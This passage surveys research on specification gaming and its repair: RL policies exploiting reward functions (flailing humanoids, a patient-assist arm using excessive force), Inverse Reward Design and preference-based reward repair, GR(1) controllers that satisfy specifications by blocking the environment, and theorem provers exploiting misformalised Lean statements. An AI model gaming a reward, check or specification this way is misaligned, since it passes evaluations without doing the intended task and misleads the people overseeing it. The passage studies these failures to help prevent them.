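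Two of the benchmark's authors checked for this by watching video clips without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether each policy had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. The most striking result came from a simulated humanoid meant to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, and the clips show robots flailing their limbs.

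By itself, the "all nine" figure doesn't show that optimizing the score made the movement unnatural. On these two tasks, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so the low-scoring policies looked just as strange. A separate test gives stronger evidence that the problem lies in the reference reward and not in the training. Hand-written policies that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reference reward as the learned ones. The reward multiplies terms for posture, speed and low effort, and apparently none of them requires anything that a person would call walking.

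Whether this counts as gaming depends on the intent. Someone who only wants the robot to get to the other side of the room may not care how it moves. A policy for scratching a patient's itch is harder to excuse. It did well on its reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. It did badly on another of the benchmark's scores, which is meant to reflect the patient's preferences. A second score can therefore expose a flaw that the first can't, provided nobody has used the second score to choose the reward.

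Replacing the score with a judge also has problems. Some methods have no access to F and instead use a model that can interpret images to rate the policies. Human ratings of success followed the benchmark score closely on the robot-arm tasks (a rank correlation of 0.78) but only loosely on the assistive tasks (0.36) and the humanoid ones (0.26). The human raters often couldn't tell from the video whether a tool was touching the patient, and a model given the same frames has the same difficulty. The model judge was also least accurate on policies with high scores, so a search that relies on it gets worse guidance as its policies improve. Its ratings of these policies differed from the score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people.

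### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the agent should treat the current reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, whereas in the work described so far the agent maximises that reward until somebody changes it.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives an example in which Alice designs a reward for a robot called Rob, which has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she tests the reward on those. Rob later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalise because Alice never thought of it. A robot that optimises the reward as written drives into the lava.

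Rob could instead reason that Alice chose a reward that worked well in the places where she tested it, none of which had lava. A reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests. So Rob can't infer from the missing penalty whether she minds lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a probability model. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote, w* the weights she really wants, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. A route ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of squares of grass it crosses, and its true value is w*·φ(ξ). The model is

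P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

where the expectation is over the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. In words, Alice is more likely to write a reward the better it makes the robot behave, by her true standards, in the environment she was thinking about. The number β says how good she is at this. When β is 0 she writes rewards at random, and when it is very large she almost always writes the best one.

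Rob then uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights Alice may have wanted from the weights she wrote. No route in M̃ crosses lava, so the lava feature is always zero there and the lava weight drops out of the formula. Reading the reward therefore doesn't change what Rob believes about lava, but it can change what he believes about the weight on grass, because grass was everywhere in the tests.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with cautious planning so that the robot acts on its uncertainty. It avoids places where the plausible rewards disagree, and so goes round the lava. The same reasoning covers a case closer to gaming. During Alice's tests, two sensors give matching readings for the target, and her reward happens to rely on one of them. Later the robot meets squares that one sensor identifies as a target and the other as grass. A robot that takes the reward literally goes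 to whichever squares it favours, but the cautious robot takes into account that Alice's tests couldn't have told the sensors apart, and picks a target that both identify. In the paper's gridworld experiments, this approach substantially outperformed taking the reward literally.

The method can lead to over-tightening. If the new terrain had been a harmless carpet, the robot would have had just as little evidence about it and might have avoided it too. The method also misses flaws that show up in the designer's own environment, because it assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour there. If the bicycle rides in circles where its designer tested it, that assumption is false, and the method will treat circling as something the designer probably wanted. Inverse reward design is therefore better at preventing an incident in a new setting than at repairing a reward after an incident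 in the old one.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* deals with the second situation. Its method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR), keeps the written reward and learns what to add to it:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

Here r_proxy is the written reward, and g is a neural network that gives a correction for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. g starts at zero. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and some other behaviour, updates g, and repeats these steps.

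The proxy plus a correction g can represent any reward. The hope is that the right correction is much simpler than the right reward. If the proxy is wrong about only one state, for example, g only has to learn a correction for that state. Because g applies to individual steps, lowering the reward for a bad state takes the same amount from every trajectory (a run of states and actions) that relied on reaching it, not just the recorded one that exposed the problem.

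PBRR uses the Bradley–Terry model to describe how people compare trajectories. The probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ is σ(r̂(τ₁) − r̂(τ₂)), where r̂(τ) is the total discounted reward of trajectory τ and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%, and if τ₁'s total is 5 points higher, it is about 99%.

Suppose an exploit earns 50 under the written reward and an honest trajectory earns 10, but the person prefers the honest one. The written reward gives that preference almost zero probability. A learned correction could fix this by adding 45 to the honest trajectory or subtracting 45 from the exploit, and a standard preference loss is the same either way. The choice matters for the repair because raising the honest trajectory's reward teaches the agent to copy that trajectory, while lowering the exploit's reward leaves the agent free to look for something better than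 either.

PBRR chooses between them with a loss that has three parts:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · mean over D⁺ of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean over D⁻ of [g(τ_preferred)²].

- L_pref is the usual preference loss, which is small when r_proxy + g agrees with the preferences.
- D⁺ contains the pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. Any net correction to either trajectory costs something, so g leaves them alone where it can.
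- D⁻ contains the pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly. A correction to the preferred trajectory costs something and a correction to the other one doesn't, so g tends to lower the bad trajectory.

In the example, adding 45 to the honest trajectory would increase the loss by λ₂ × 45², while subtracting 45 from the exploit would not increase it. This reflects a guess that written rewards go wrong by giving too much reward to bad behaviour, not too little to good behaviour. Because the guess can be mistaken, the method sets both weights to 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. As the number of pairs that the written reward ranks correctly grows, the weights shrink and the preferences count for more.

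### Which trajectories to compare

A person can compare only a limited number of trajectories, and most pairs provide very little information for correcting the reward function. PBRR compares trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from a *reference policy*. The reference policy can come from a few demonstrations, simple rules or an older system, and it doesn't have to perform well.

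A small case from the paper's appendix, with numbers added here, shows why this helps. An agent has four options and picks one.

| Option | Written reward | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| C (reference policy) | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 6 |

The agent picks A. In both cases the person prefers C to A, and the correction lowers A's reward below C's. The agent now picks D. In case 1, D is the best option, and one comparison was enough to find it. A method that compared random pairs of options would have to draw A by chance, which takes n/2 comparisons on average with n options.

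In case 2, the person compares D with C and prefers D. The written reward already ranks D above C, so the correction does not change, and the agent stays with D and never tries B. The repair has stopped the exploit and improved on the reference policy, but it has missed B, the best honest behaviour, and later comparisons will not show this.

If D had been another exploit, worse than C, the person would have preferred C again and the method would have lowered D's reward in the next round. So PBRR may still have to correct exploits one after another, like the programmers in Arbital's story.

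### What the experiments found

The paper tests PBRR in four simulated environments in which a plausible reward leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | What the policy learned to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Self-driving cars block the slip road so that nobody can join the motorway | 361 |
| Pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |
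| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | 361 |

The main results use a scale on which the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained directly on the true reward scores 1. PBRR ended above 0 in all four environments. After two updates, which took 722 comparisons in the tomato environment and 12,482 in the pandemic environment, it scored well above every competing method except in traffic control, where it tied with a method that learned a reward from scratch. Over nine repeated runs, it significantly outperformed every competing method in at least one round in each environment other than traffic control. No competing method significantly outperformed it in any environment once the comparisons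 had begun.

The tomato task is simple enough to show why the other methods failed. The method that learned from scratch was trained on 1,800 comparisons in which visiting more tomatoes was better. The reward it learned favored standing on a tomato, so its agent stayed on a single plant. As in the bicycle example, the agent was rewarded for every moment on a tomato when it should have been rewarded only for the first visit.

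A competing method also learned a correction, but it compared only its own policies' trajectories with one another, and it got stuck for a different reason. All of its trajectories went towards the sprinkler, and the better ones passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward for those tomatoes, which gave the agent even less incentive to explore the rest of the garden. More comparisons of the same kind didn't help.

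PBRR itself got stuck when the researchers removed the two extra terms from its loss. The reference policy watered three of the tomatoes, and the simulated labels usually favored it in the early rounds. Training with the standard loss therefore raised the reward for those three, and the agent went to them and ignored the others. These failures support the idea that both parts of the method matter, but removing just one of the extra terms did harm only in the pandemic and insulin tasks.

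PBRR does not depend on its assumption that written rewards are too generous. It also did better than the other methods when it started from rewards that were too harsh on good behaviour, although the tomato task then needed more comparisons. But it failed to find a nearly optimal policy when a random neural network replaced the written reward, so it does need a starting reward worth repairing.

### How long the repair lasts

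Knox and colleagues' worry about longer training applies to learned repairs as well. The PBRR researchers trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards, for much longer than they had trained during the repair. The policies stayed good in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but got worse in the insulin task.

The paper doesn't say what the insulin policies did wrong. The repaired reward may still have had an exploit that only a longer search could reach, like the one worth 30 in the toy case, which would explain the result. The researchers recommend training new policies for the same length of time as during the repair. That is sensible advice for the user, but it limits the search without improving the reward.

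### Two guarantees and what they assume

The paper proves a bound on *regret*, the total true reward that the compared policies lose over all rounds relative to the best possible policy. After T rounds, regret is at most proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average loss per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds makes it about ten times smaller.

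The theorem needs several assumptions:

- A trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features.
- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The weights and the features have known limits on their size.

It also needs a more careful version of the method, which tracks the policies that could still be the best. This version compares the current policy with the reference policy only when that pair would be informative enough. Otherwise it switches to the pair with the greatest uncertainty. A setting, C₁, controls how readily it switches.

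The experiments above set C₁ to zero, which turns the switching off, because the calculations it requires are intractable in complicated environments. The bound therefore doesn't cover the version that got the good results. The researchers ran the version with switching on three tiny random problems with six states and three actions, and its regret grew more slowly than √T, as the theorem predicts. Even there, they had to shrink the theorem's margin for uncertainty because the full margin never ruled out any policy.

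The bound matches, up to constants, what an earlier method achieved without a written reward, and it does not get smaller when the written reward is nearly right. It therefore shows that starting from a written reward does no great harm in the worst case, but it does not explain the savings in the experiments.

The theorem mentioned earlier, that the repaired policy at least matches the reference policy once it stops changing, does apply when C₁ is zero. It assumes noiseless preferences over every relevant pair of trajectories. In the experiments, a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual one, which helps in practice because anyone can produce a random policy. But with a random reference, the theorem guarantees only that the result will be no worse than random, so a user who wants a meaningful guarantee still has to supply a decent reference policy.

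### Who supplies the preferences

In these experiments, a program, not a person, compared the trajectories. It calculated each trajectory's true return and generated the labels from those returns, with some randomness. The researchers say that collecting so many judgements from experts would have cost too much, which is plausible, since one round of the pandemic task needs 6,241 of them.

On the tomato task, a small increase in label noise did not affect the method's performance, but doubling the noise setting reduced it. With the doubled setting, a pair that had received the right label 90% of the time received it 75% of the time.

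Random noise in the labels is probably an easier problem than consistent mistakes, because it averages out over enough comparisons. The simulated labels took into account everything in the true reward, including health risks and political costs that a person watching a recording might miss. In the study of iterative reward design, human raters thought robots did better on the assistive tasks than the benchmark score indicated. The raters could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching its target. If PBRR had learned from those raters, their labels would have provided little evidence for correcting a reward that gave credit for holding the tool close to the patient without touching.

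## Temporal-logic specifications repaired from counterexamples

If the specification is a temporal-logic formula, a program can search for certain failures and show exactly how they happen. With reward functions, somebody had to notice bad behaviour or compare trajectories before a repair could begin.

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always p", written □p, means p holds at every step. "Eventually p", ◇p, means p holds now or at some later step, and "next p", ○p, means p holds one step from now. □◇p means p holds infinitely often, so however long you wait, it will hold again. The formulas below also use ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then".

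A system that reacts to its environment can rarely guarantee anything unconditionally, so engineers often write its specification as "assumptions → guarantees", meaning that if the environment satisfies the assumptions, the system will satisfy the guarantees. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a widely used class of such formulas. Both sides can contain conditions on the first step, rules for every step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often.

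*Synthesis* means building a controller automatically from the formula. It works like a game in which, at each step, the environment sets its signals and then the controller sets its own. The formula is *realizable* if some controller makes it true whatever the environment does. Otherwise, the environment has a *counterstrategy*, a way to make the formula false against any controller. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time for temporal logic in general but polynomial time for GR(1).

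### Adding assumptions until a controller exists

*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) starts with an unrealizable formula and adds assumptions until a controller exists. In its example, the environment controls a request signal r and a clear signal c, and the system controls a grant signal g and a valid signal v. The specification starts with four guarantees and no assumptions.

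- □(r → ○◇g): a grant eventually follows every request.
- □((c ∨ g) → ○¬g): there is no grant in the step after a clear or a grant.
- □(c → ¬v): v is low whenever c is high.
- □◇(g ∧ v): a valid grant happens infinitely often.

The repair then goes as follows.

1. The synthesis tool finds a counterstrategy, which is to keep r and c high forever. The third guarantee then forces v to stay low, so the fourth fails.
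2. The algorithm looks for statements that are true of every run of the counterstrategy, such as "from some point on, r stays high". The negation of any such statement is an assumption that excludes the counterstrategy. One candidate is □◇¬r, which requires r to be low infinitely often.
3. With this assumption in place, the tool finds a second counterstrategy. The environment now lowers r from time to time but still keeps c high forever.
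4. The algorithm derives more candidates from the second counterstrategy and adds them to the first assumption. It goes on until a controller exists or the search reaches a depth limit.

The second counterstrategy is a case of displacement, though here the environment does the searching. The first assumption restricted r, but c alone had made the fourth guarantee impossible to satisfy.

Alur and colleagues list three repairs that work. Two force c to stay low permanently, one from the first step and the other from the second, and Alur and colleagues warn that the designer may not want this. The third requires r to be low infinitely often, and c to be low both whenever r is low and one step later.

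The guarantees need only a weaker assumption than any of these. The third guarantee requires c to be low in the same step as a valid grant, and the second requires it to be low in the step before. So it is enough that c is low for two steps in a row infinitely often. The algorithm builds assumptions in three fixed shapes, none of which can express this directly.

Alur and colleagues also tried a problem with a known answer. They took the specification of a communication bus and deleted the assumption that the bus is ready infinitely often. The algorithm's first repair restored that assumption, but another banned one device from requesting the bus at any time after the first step. Both repairs make the formula realizable. The loop can determine whether a controller exists and, if none does, how the environment can defeat every attempt. Only a person can judge whether the formula matches the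 intent, which here includes letting devices use the bus.

### Removing unnecessary assumptions

A controller is guaranteed to meet its specification only while its assumptions hold, so every unnecessary assumption makes it less useful. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, examine the same request-and-grant example after the first repair. An existing method first adds □◇¬c, which is not enough because the environment can lower c for only one step at a time. The method then adds □(¬v → ○¬c), which requires c to be low in the step after any step where v is low.

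The second of these makes the first redundant. The controller has to keep v low whenever c is high, so c must drop one step later and is therefore low infinitely often.

Their algorithm records which counterstrategies each assumption excludes, and deletes an assumption if the others already exclude the same counterstrategies. The controller then works in more environments, engineers have less to read, and the tool computes the next counterstrategy faster.

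The new algorithm ran for 24 hours on each of six case studies. For a robot that sorts Lego pieces, an ordinary search found 28 repairs with three to six assumptions each. The new algorithm's repairs each had a single assumption, and 26 of the 28 ordinary repairs contained one of these assumptions plus others they didn't need. On the largest bus specification, the new algorithm found no repairs, while the ordinary search found ten. A hybrid of the two found three, one of which made parts of all ten ordinary repairs redundant.

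The number of assumptions is only a rough guide to how restrictive they are. The single assumption "c is never high" is stricter than □◇¬c and □(¬v → ○¬c) combined.

### Assumptions and guarantees pull in opposite directions

A formula of the form "assumptions → guarantees" accepts a run if an assumption fails or all the guarantees hold. Adding an assumption gives a run another way to satisfy the formula, so the set S of accepted runs grows and the requirement on the system weakens. Adding a guarantee shrinks S and strengthens the requirement.

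Adding assumptions therefore can't remove any behaviour from the gap, and may add more. It instead solves the problem of a specification that was too strict for any controller to meet.

Alur and colleagues illustrate both changes with a three-floor lift. The lift has to answer every call and may go up only if someone has pressed a button. The designer then adds a guarantee that it will visit every floor infinitely often. This makes the specification unrealizable, because the lift can't leave the bottom floor if nobody presses a button. The algorithm suggests assuming that someone presses a button infinitely often.

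The designer could instead delete the rule that the lift goes up only when called. The algorithm can't make this change because it only adds assumptions. If the designer wanted the lift to keep moving in a building that may be empty, the added assumption would make the formula realizable but defeat its purpose.

### Controllers that make the assumptions false

A controller can also satisfy the formula by making an assumption fail. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player on the team gets injured, and then injures one.

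Suppose a robot has to answer requests that people make by pressing a button. Let p mean that someone is pressing the button, a that the robot answers, and b that the robot is standing in front of the button. When the robot stands there, nobody can reach the button in the next step, so the environment satisfies □(b → ○¬p). The robot has to answer infinitely often, □◇a, but only when someone is pressing the button, □(a → p).

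This specification is unrealizable, because people might never press the button. The obvious repair is to assume □◇p, that someone presses it infinitely often. A controller can then satisfy the formula by keeping the robot away from the button and answering every press. But it can also satisfy the formula by parking the robot in front of the button forever, so that no one can press it. This makes the assumption □◇p false, so the whole formula is true even though the controller never answers anyone.

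GR(1) tools often use a stricter reading of the formula, in which the system must keep its "always" guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its "always" assumptions. Bloem and colleagues test this on a system that must grant every request one step later. The environment must make infinitely many requests but may not repeat one until it gets a grant. A system that never grants anything therefore prevents further requests and makes the assumptions false. The stricter reading rules this out because the system violates its guarantee at a definite step, before the environment has violated any assumption. If the grant only has to come "eventually", there is no such step, and the stricter reading no longer rules the system out. It fails to rule out the blocking robot for the same reason.

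Synthesis tools do produce controllers like this. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a small maze in which a robot has to keep visiting two corners. The specification assumes that a moving obstacle will keep visiting the other two. The standard algorithm produced a robot that waits for the obstacle to leave one of its corners, moves in and stays there forever.

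The standard algorithm returned a blocking controller in all five sizes of maze tested where blocking was possible. In the smallest maze, this controller had 10 states, while one that let both robots reach their goals had 46. In the widest, they had 397 and 14,259 states. The algorithm accepts any way of making the formula true, and in these mazes blocking was much simpler than taking turns.

### Forbidding the blocking action or protecting the assumption

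The quickest repair for the button robot is □¬b, which forbids it from ever standing in front of the button. This also stops it from passing the button on its way elsewhere. A looser version, □◇¬b, requires it to be away from the button infinitely often.

Now suppose the robot also has a trolley that it can park in front of the button. The designer adds the same rule for the trolley. The robot and the trolley can then take turns blocking the button, so that each is away infinitely often but the button is never free. The designer would have to require both to be away at the same time, and then consider other ways to block access, such as locked doors.

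Majumdar and colleagues instead require the controller to be *non-conflicting*. After any finite sequence of steps that can occur under the controller, the environment must still be able to continue in a way that fulfils its "infinitely often" assumptions. The robot may stand in front of the button for a while, but people must always still be able to press the button infinitely often. The requirement doesn't mention the robot's position or the trolley, so it covers every kind of blocking that the model includes.

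They show that no extra GR(1) formula can replace this requirement. Suppose one robot blocks the button until somebody rings a bell, and another blocks it whatever happens. If nobody rings the bell, both produce the same run. The first robot is non-conflicting, because somebody could have rung the bell, but the second isn't. A temporal-logic formula of the kind used here is true or false of each run separately, so its truth can't depend on what would have happened if somebody had rung the bell.

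A *vacuity check*, which tests whether part of a formula affects the result, can also detect the blocking robot. The check replaces all the guarantees with "false" and tests whether the controller still satisfies the formula. The blocking robot's controller does, so the guarantees had no effect on it. The same test catches assumptions that contradict one another, which make any controller correct, just as contradictory hypotheses make a theorem trivial to prove. Automated repair can easily produce such assumptions. In a case study of a self-balancing robot, the ordinary search that Cavezza and colleagues used for comparison explored 1,980 sets of assumptions and produced 401 contradictory ones. Alur and colleagues discard contradictory candidates before testing whether a controller exists.

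The table applies these repairs to six ways the robot could behave. In each case it answers any press that it allows.

| Behaviour | □¬b | □◇¬b, and the same for the trolley | Vacuity check | Non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot parks in front of the button forever | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Robot parks the trolley there forever | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
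| Robot and trolley take turns | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Robot blocks the button for good after the first press at night | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Robot steps aside for one second a year | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Robot sometimes passes in front of the button | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The vacuity check misses the robot that starts blocking after a press at night, because the guarantees still constrain the robot in some runs. If people press the button only by day, the assumption holds and the robot has to answer them. Non-conflictingness is stricter because it must hold after every possible history, including one with a press at night.

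The robot that steps aside for one second a year passes even this test, because people could in principle press the button during that second. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a "maximally flexible" environment, which is the underlying problem. In the maze, a controller may leave the obstacle only one route to its goal, and if the obstacle has to go back and recharge first, the controller blocks it. Their algorithm was also about ten times slower than the standard one on the mazes where blocking was possible, although its worst-case time grows at the same rate.

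A designer can also check the specification before building anything. Bloem and colleagues describe a test that swaps the two players and checks whether the environment can fulfil its assumptions whatever the system does. If the environment can, no controller can falsify them. The button specification fails this test, which is a useful warning, but a good controller exists for that specification, so the test is too strict to be a general requirement. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines environment assumptions to exclude strategies for making them false.

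### Repairs after deployment

Assumptions can also fail when the controller does nothing to violate them. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If one too many arrives, the formula no longer requires the system to do anything, so the system could stop serving planes altogether.

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair the specification while a learning agent is running. They use a *shield*, a program that overrides the agent's actions when they would violate the specification. In one test, the agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump has to run after high water and stay off after methane, and the specification assumes that the two never occur together.

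When high water and methane did occur together, the method first weakened the assumption to allow it. The controller then had to keep its guarantees in more situations. No controller could do so, so the method also weakened a guarantee, requiring pumping at high water only if there is no methane. Such a repair provably always gives a realizable specification, allows the event that caused the trouble, and makes neither the assumptions nor the guarantees stricter.

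With the adaptive shield, the agent satisfied the repaired guarantees in every evaluation, while a fixed controller built from the original specification never did. But the test defined success as satisfying the repaired guarantees, so it can't show that the method gave up the right guarantee. Keeping the pump on despite the methane would also be consistent with the theorem, but it could blow up the mine.

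Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, study how to choose between possible repairs. Replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" meets the formal conditions for a repair, so they need further criteria. For example, they prefer the repair with stronger guarantees when two repairs have the same assumptions.

Their example is an arbiter that shares a bus between two devices. It must eventually grant every request, but must not grant any while the bus is locked. The specification assumes that the bus never locks. When a lock violated this assumption, an earlier method deleted both the assumption and the rule against granting during a lock. They suggest two weaker assumptions that would let the designer keep every guarantee.

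One assumption is □◇a, where a now means that the bus is unlocked. The arbiter can wait for the bus to unlock and then grant the requests. It doesn't control the lock, so it can't make the assumption false.

Their other suggestion is □((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a), where g₁ and g₂ are grants to the two devices. It assumes that the bus is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants a request, which is logically equivalent to the guarantee that the arbiter grants nothing while the bus is locked. Suppose the bus locks permanently while a request is waiting. Under the plain reading, if the arbiter obeys the lock, the assumption holds but the request is never granted, so the specification is false. If the arbiter grants the request anyway, the assumption fails and the specification is true, so the arbiter can satisfy the specification only by violating one of its guarantees. Under the stricter reading, no controller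 can satisfy it.

A repair can leave the text of every guarantee unchanged and still let the controller break one. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible rather than because they describe the environment accurately.

Language models may make such problems easier to see. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair robot controllers after an assumption has failed, and describes the controllers' strategies in ordinary language. A designer is more likely to notice "grants access while the bus is locked" in a description than in a formula, if the description is accurate.

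## Theorem statements and program contracts corrected after trivial proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. A proof counts if a program called the kernel accepts it, however trivial the proof is. The theorem statement is therefore a specification, and a slightly wrong statement can lead to a correct but useless proof.

A formal statement may differ from the informal problem it is meant to encode, so that a valid proof settles the wrong question, or the checking software may have a bug and accept something that isn't a proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that these faults need separate repairs, since rewriting a statement can't fix the checker and a better checker will still accept a proof of the wrong statement.

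### A contradiction and a convention

Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem about infinite sequences whose smallest period is 3, such as a, b, c, a, b, c, and so on. They write two hypotheses:

- Shifting the sequence by 3 places leaves it unchanged.
- For every natural number k less than 3, shifting it by k places changes it.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so k can be 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it. No sequence can therefore meet the second hypothesis. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from these hypotheses, even 0 = 1. Requiring 0 < k < 3 fixes the statement.

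CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, had this mistake in an olympiad problem about periodic words. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that a later version corrects it.

They found a related error in FormalMath, a larger benchmark, that is easy to fix only partly. The problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version omits "positive". Lean gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1, which makes the theorem trivially true. Restricting the hypothesis to positive n removes the contradiction, but the conclusion still covers n = 0, where it requires 0 to divide a₀. That holds only if a₀ is 0, which the hypothesis no longer guarantees. The theorem is now false, so the author has to restrict the conclusion to positive n as well.

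Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Its mathematical library, Mathlib, gives functions a value even where mathematicians leave them undefined. Dividing by zero and taking the square root of −1 both give 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. So the statement "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0", which is false in ordinary mathematics, has a one-line proof in Lean that takes x = 0. Adding the condition x ≠ 0 makes the statement false in Lean too.

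A convention can also make a true statement false. Another FormalMath problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so N contains all of M plus the number 1. The Lean version does the subtraction in the natural numbers, where b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, so M now contains all of N plus the number 2. Requiring b ≥ 4 would avoid the incorrect zeros, but it would also remove 1 and 2 from the intended N. Doing the subtraction in the integers corrects the statement and keeps both numbers in N.

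### What 291 corrections left behind

Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of research problems written in Lean, many of them unsolved. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the collection, reports 7,559 statements and 291 corrections to statements that didn't mean what they were supposed to. In 140 cases, the person translating the problem had misrepresented it, for example by leaving out a hypothesis. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean represents things, and only 16 came from mistakes in the source.

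One definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. The corrected definition checks only the coefficients up to the degree.

The maintainers look for such mistakes by running AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, on the collection. According to the paper, most of the proofs and disproofs it finds come from mistakes in the statements. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to one draft because the draft required certain parts of an infinite graph to need exactly ℵ₀ colours (the smallest infinite number), while one of the original papers had said at most ℵ₀.

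An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements that weren't open conjectures still found 14 that didn't match their source. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems and at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. *Formal Conjectures* treats 14% as a lower bound. Half the sample consisted of tests, supporting results and textbook exercises, most of which already have proofs in the collection, so the rate among research problems could well be higher.

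The audit used a frozen version, which the maintainers never change so that scores stay comparable. They put corrections into the next version. This is reasonable, but anyone who uses the old version for comparison also gets its known mistakes.

### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Harmonic's theorem prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on Lean Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, Kevin Buzzard asked someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy".

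He was right to ask, though accounts of what was wrong differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say Aristotle exploited a misformalisation. *Formal Conjectures* agrees that the Lean statement initially had an unintended extra hypothesis, but adds that Aristotle's proof never used it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who traces the error to a key hypothesis that Erdős himself left out. Without it, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion, but nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

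Tao's explanation fits best with a proof that didn't need the extra hypothesis in the Lean statement. Including that hypothesis was a mistake, but it made no difference, because an exact translation of the website's statement would have had the same easy proof. Deleting it therefore corrects the translation but leaves the problem easy. The more important correction is to restore the hypothesis that Erdős left out, which gives the harder problem.

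The source for problem 728 gave a lower bound for a sum but no upper bound, which made the problem trivial, so contributors added an upper bound to the formal statement.

### Repaired benchmarks

miniF2F is a set of 488 mostly competition-style problems that researchers have used for years to compare theorem provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40% of its formal statements, and says that most of the problems were simpler than intended. One olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. A widely used Lean version asks only for the inequality.

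DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, "solved" a misstated miniF2F problem by deriving a contradiction. In a May 2025 discussion of this case on the Lean Zulip, Thomas Zhu suggested that the model might have learned during training to spot and exploit such errors. That is plausible, but a single proof is weak evidence for it.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* introduced a repaired benchmark, miniF2F-v2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on its two versions and found eight defects in each, all with a machine-checked certificate that a statement was unprovable or vacuous. They found none in a separate correction of miniF2F by Harmonic. But Harmonic's version states one problem as just 2⁶ + 6² = 100, whereas the original defines a new operation, a * b = aᵇ + bᵃ, and the task is to prove that 2 * 6 = 100. The shorter statement is true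 and has no contradictory hypotheses, so the automatic checks don't flag it.

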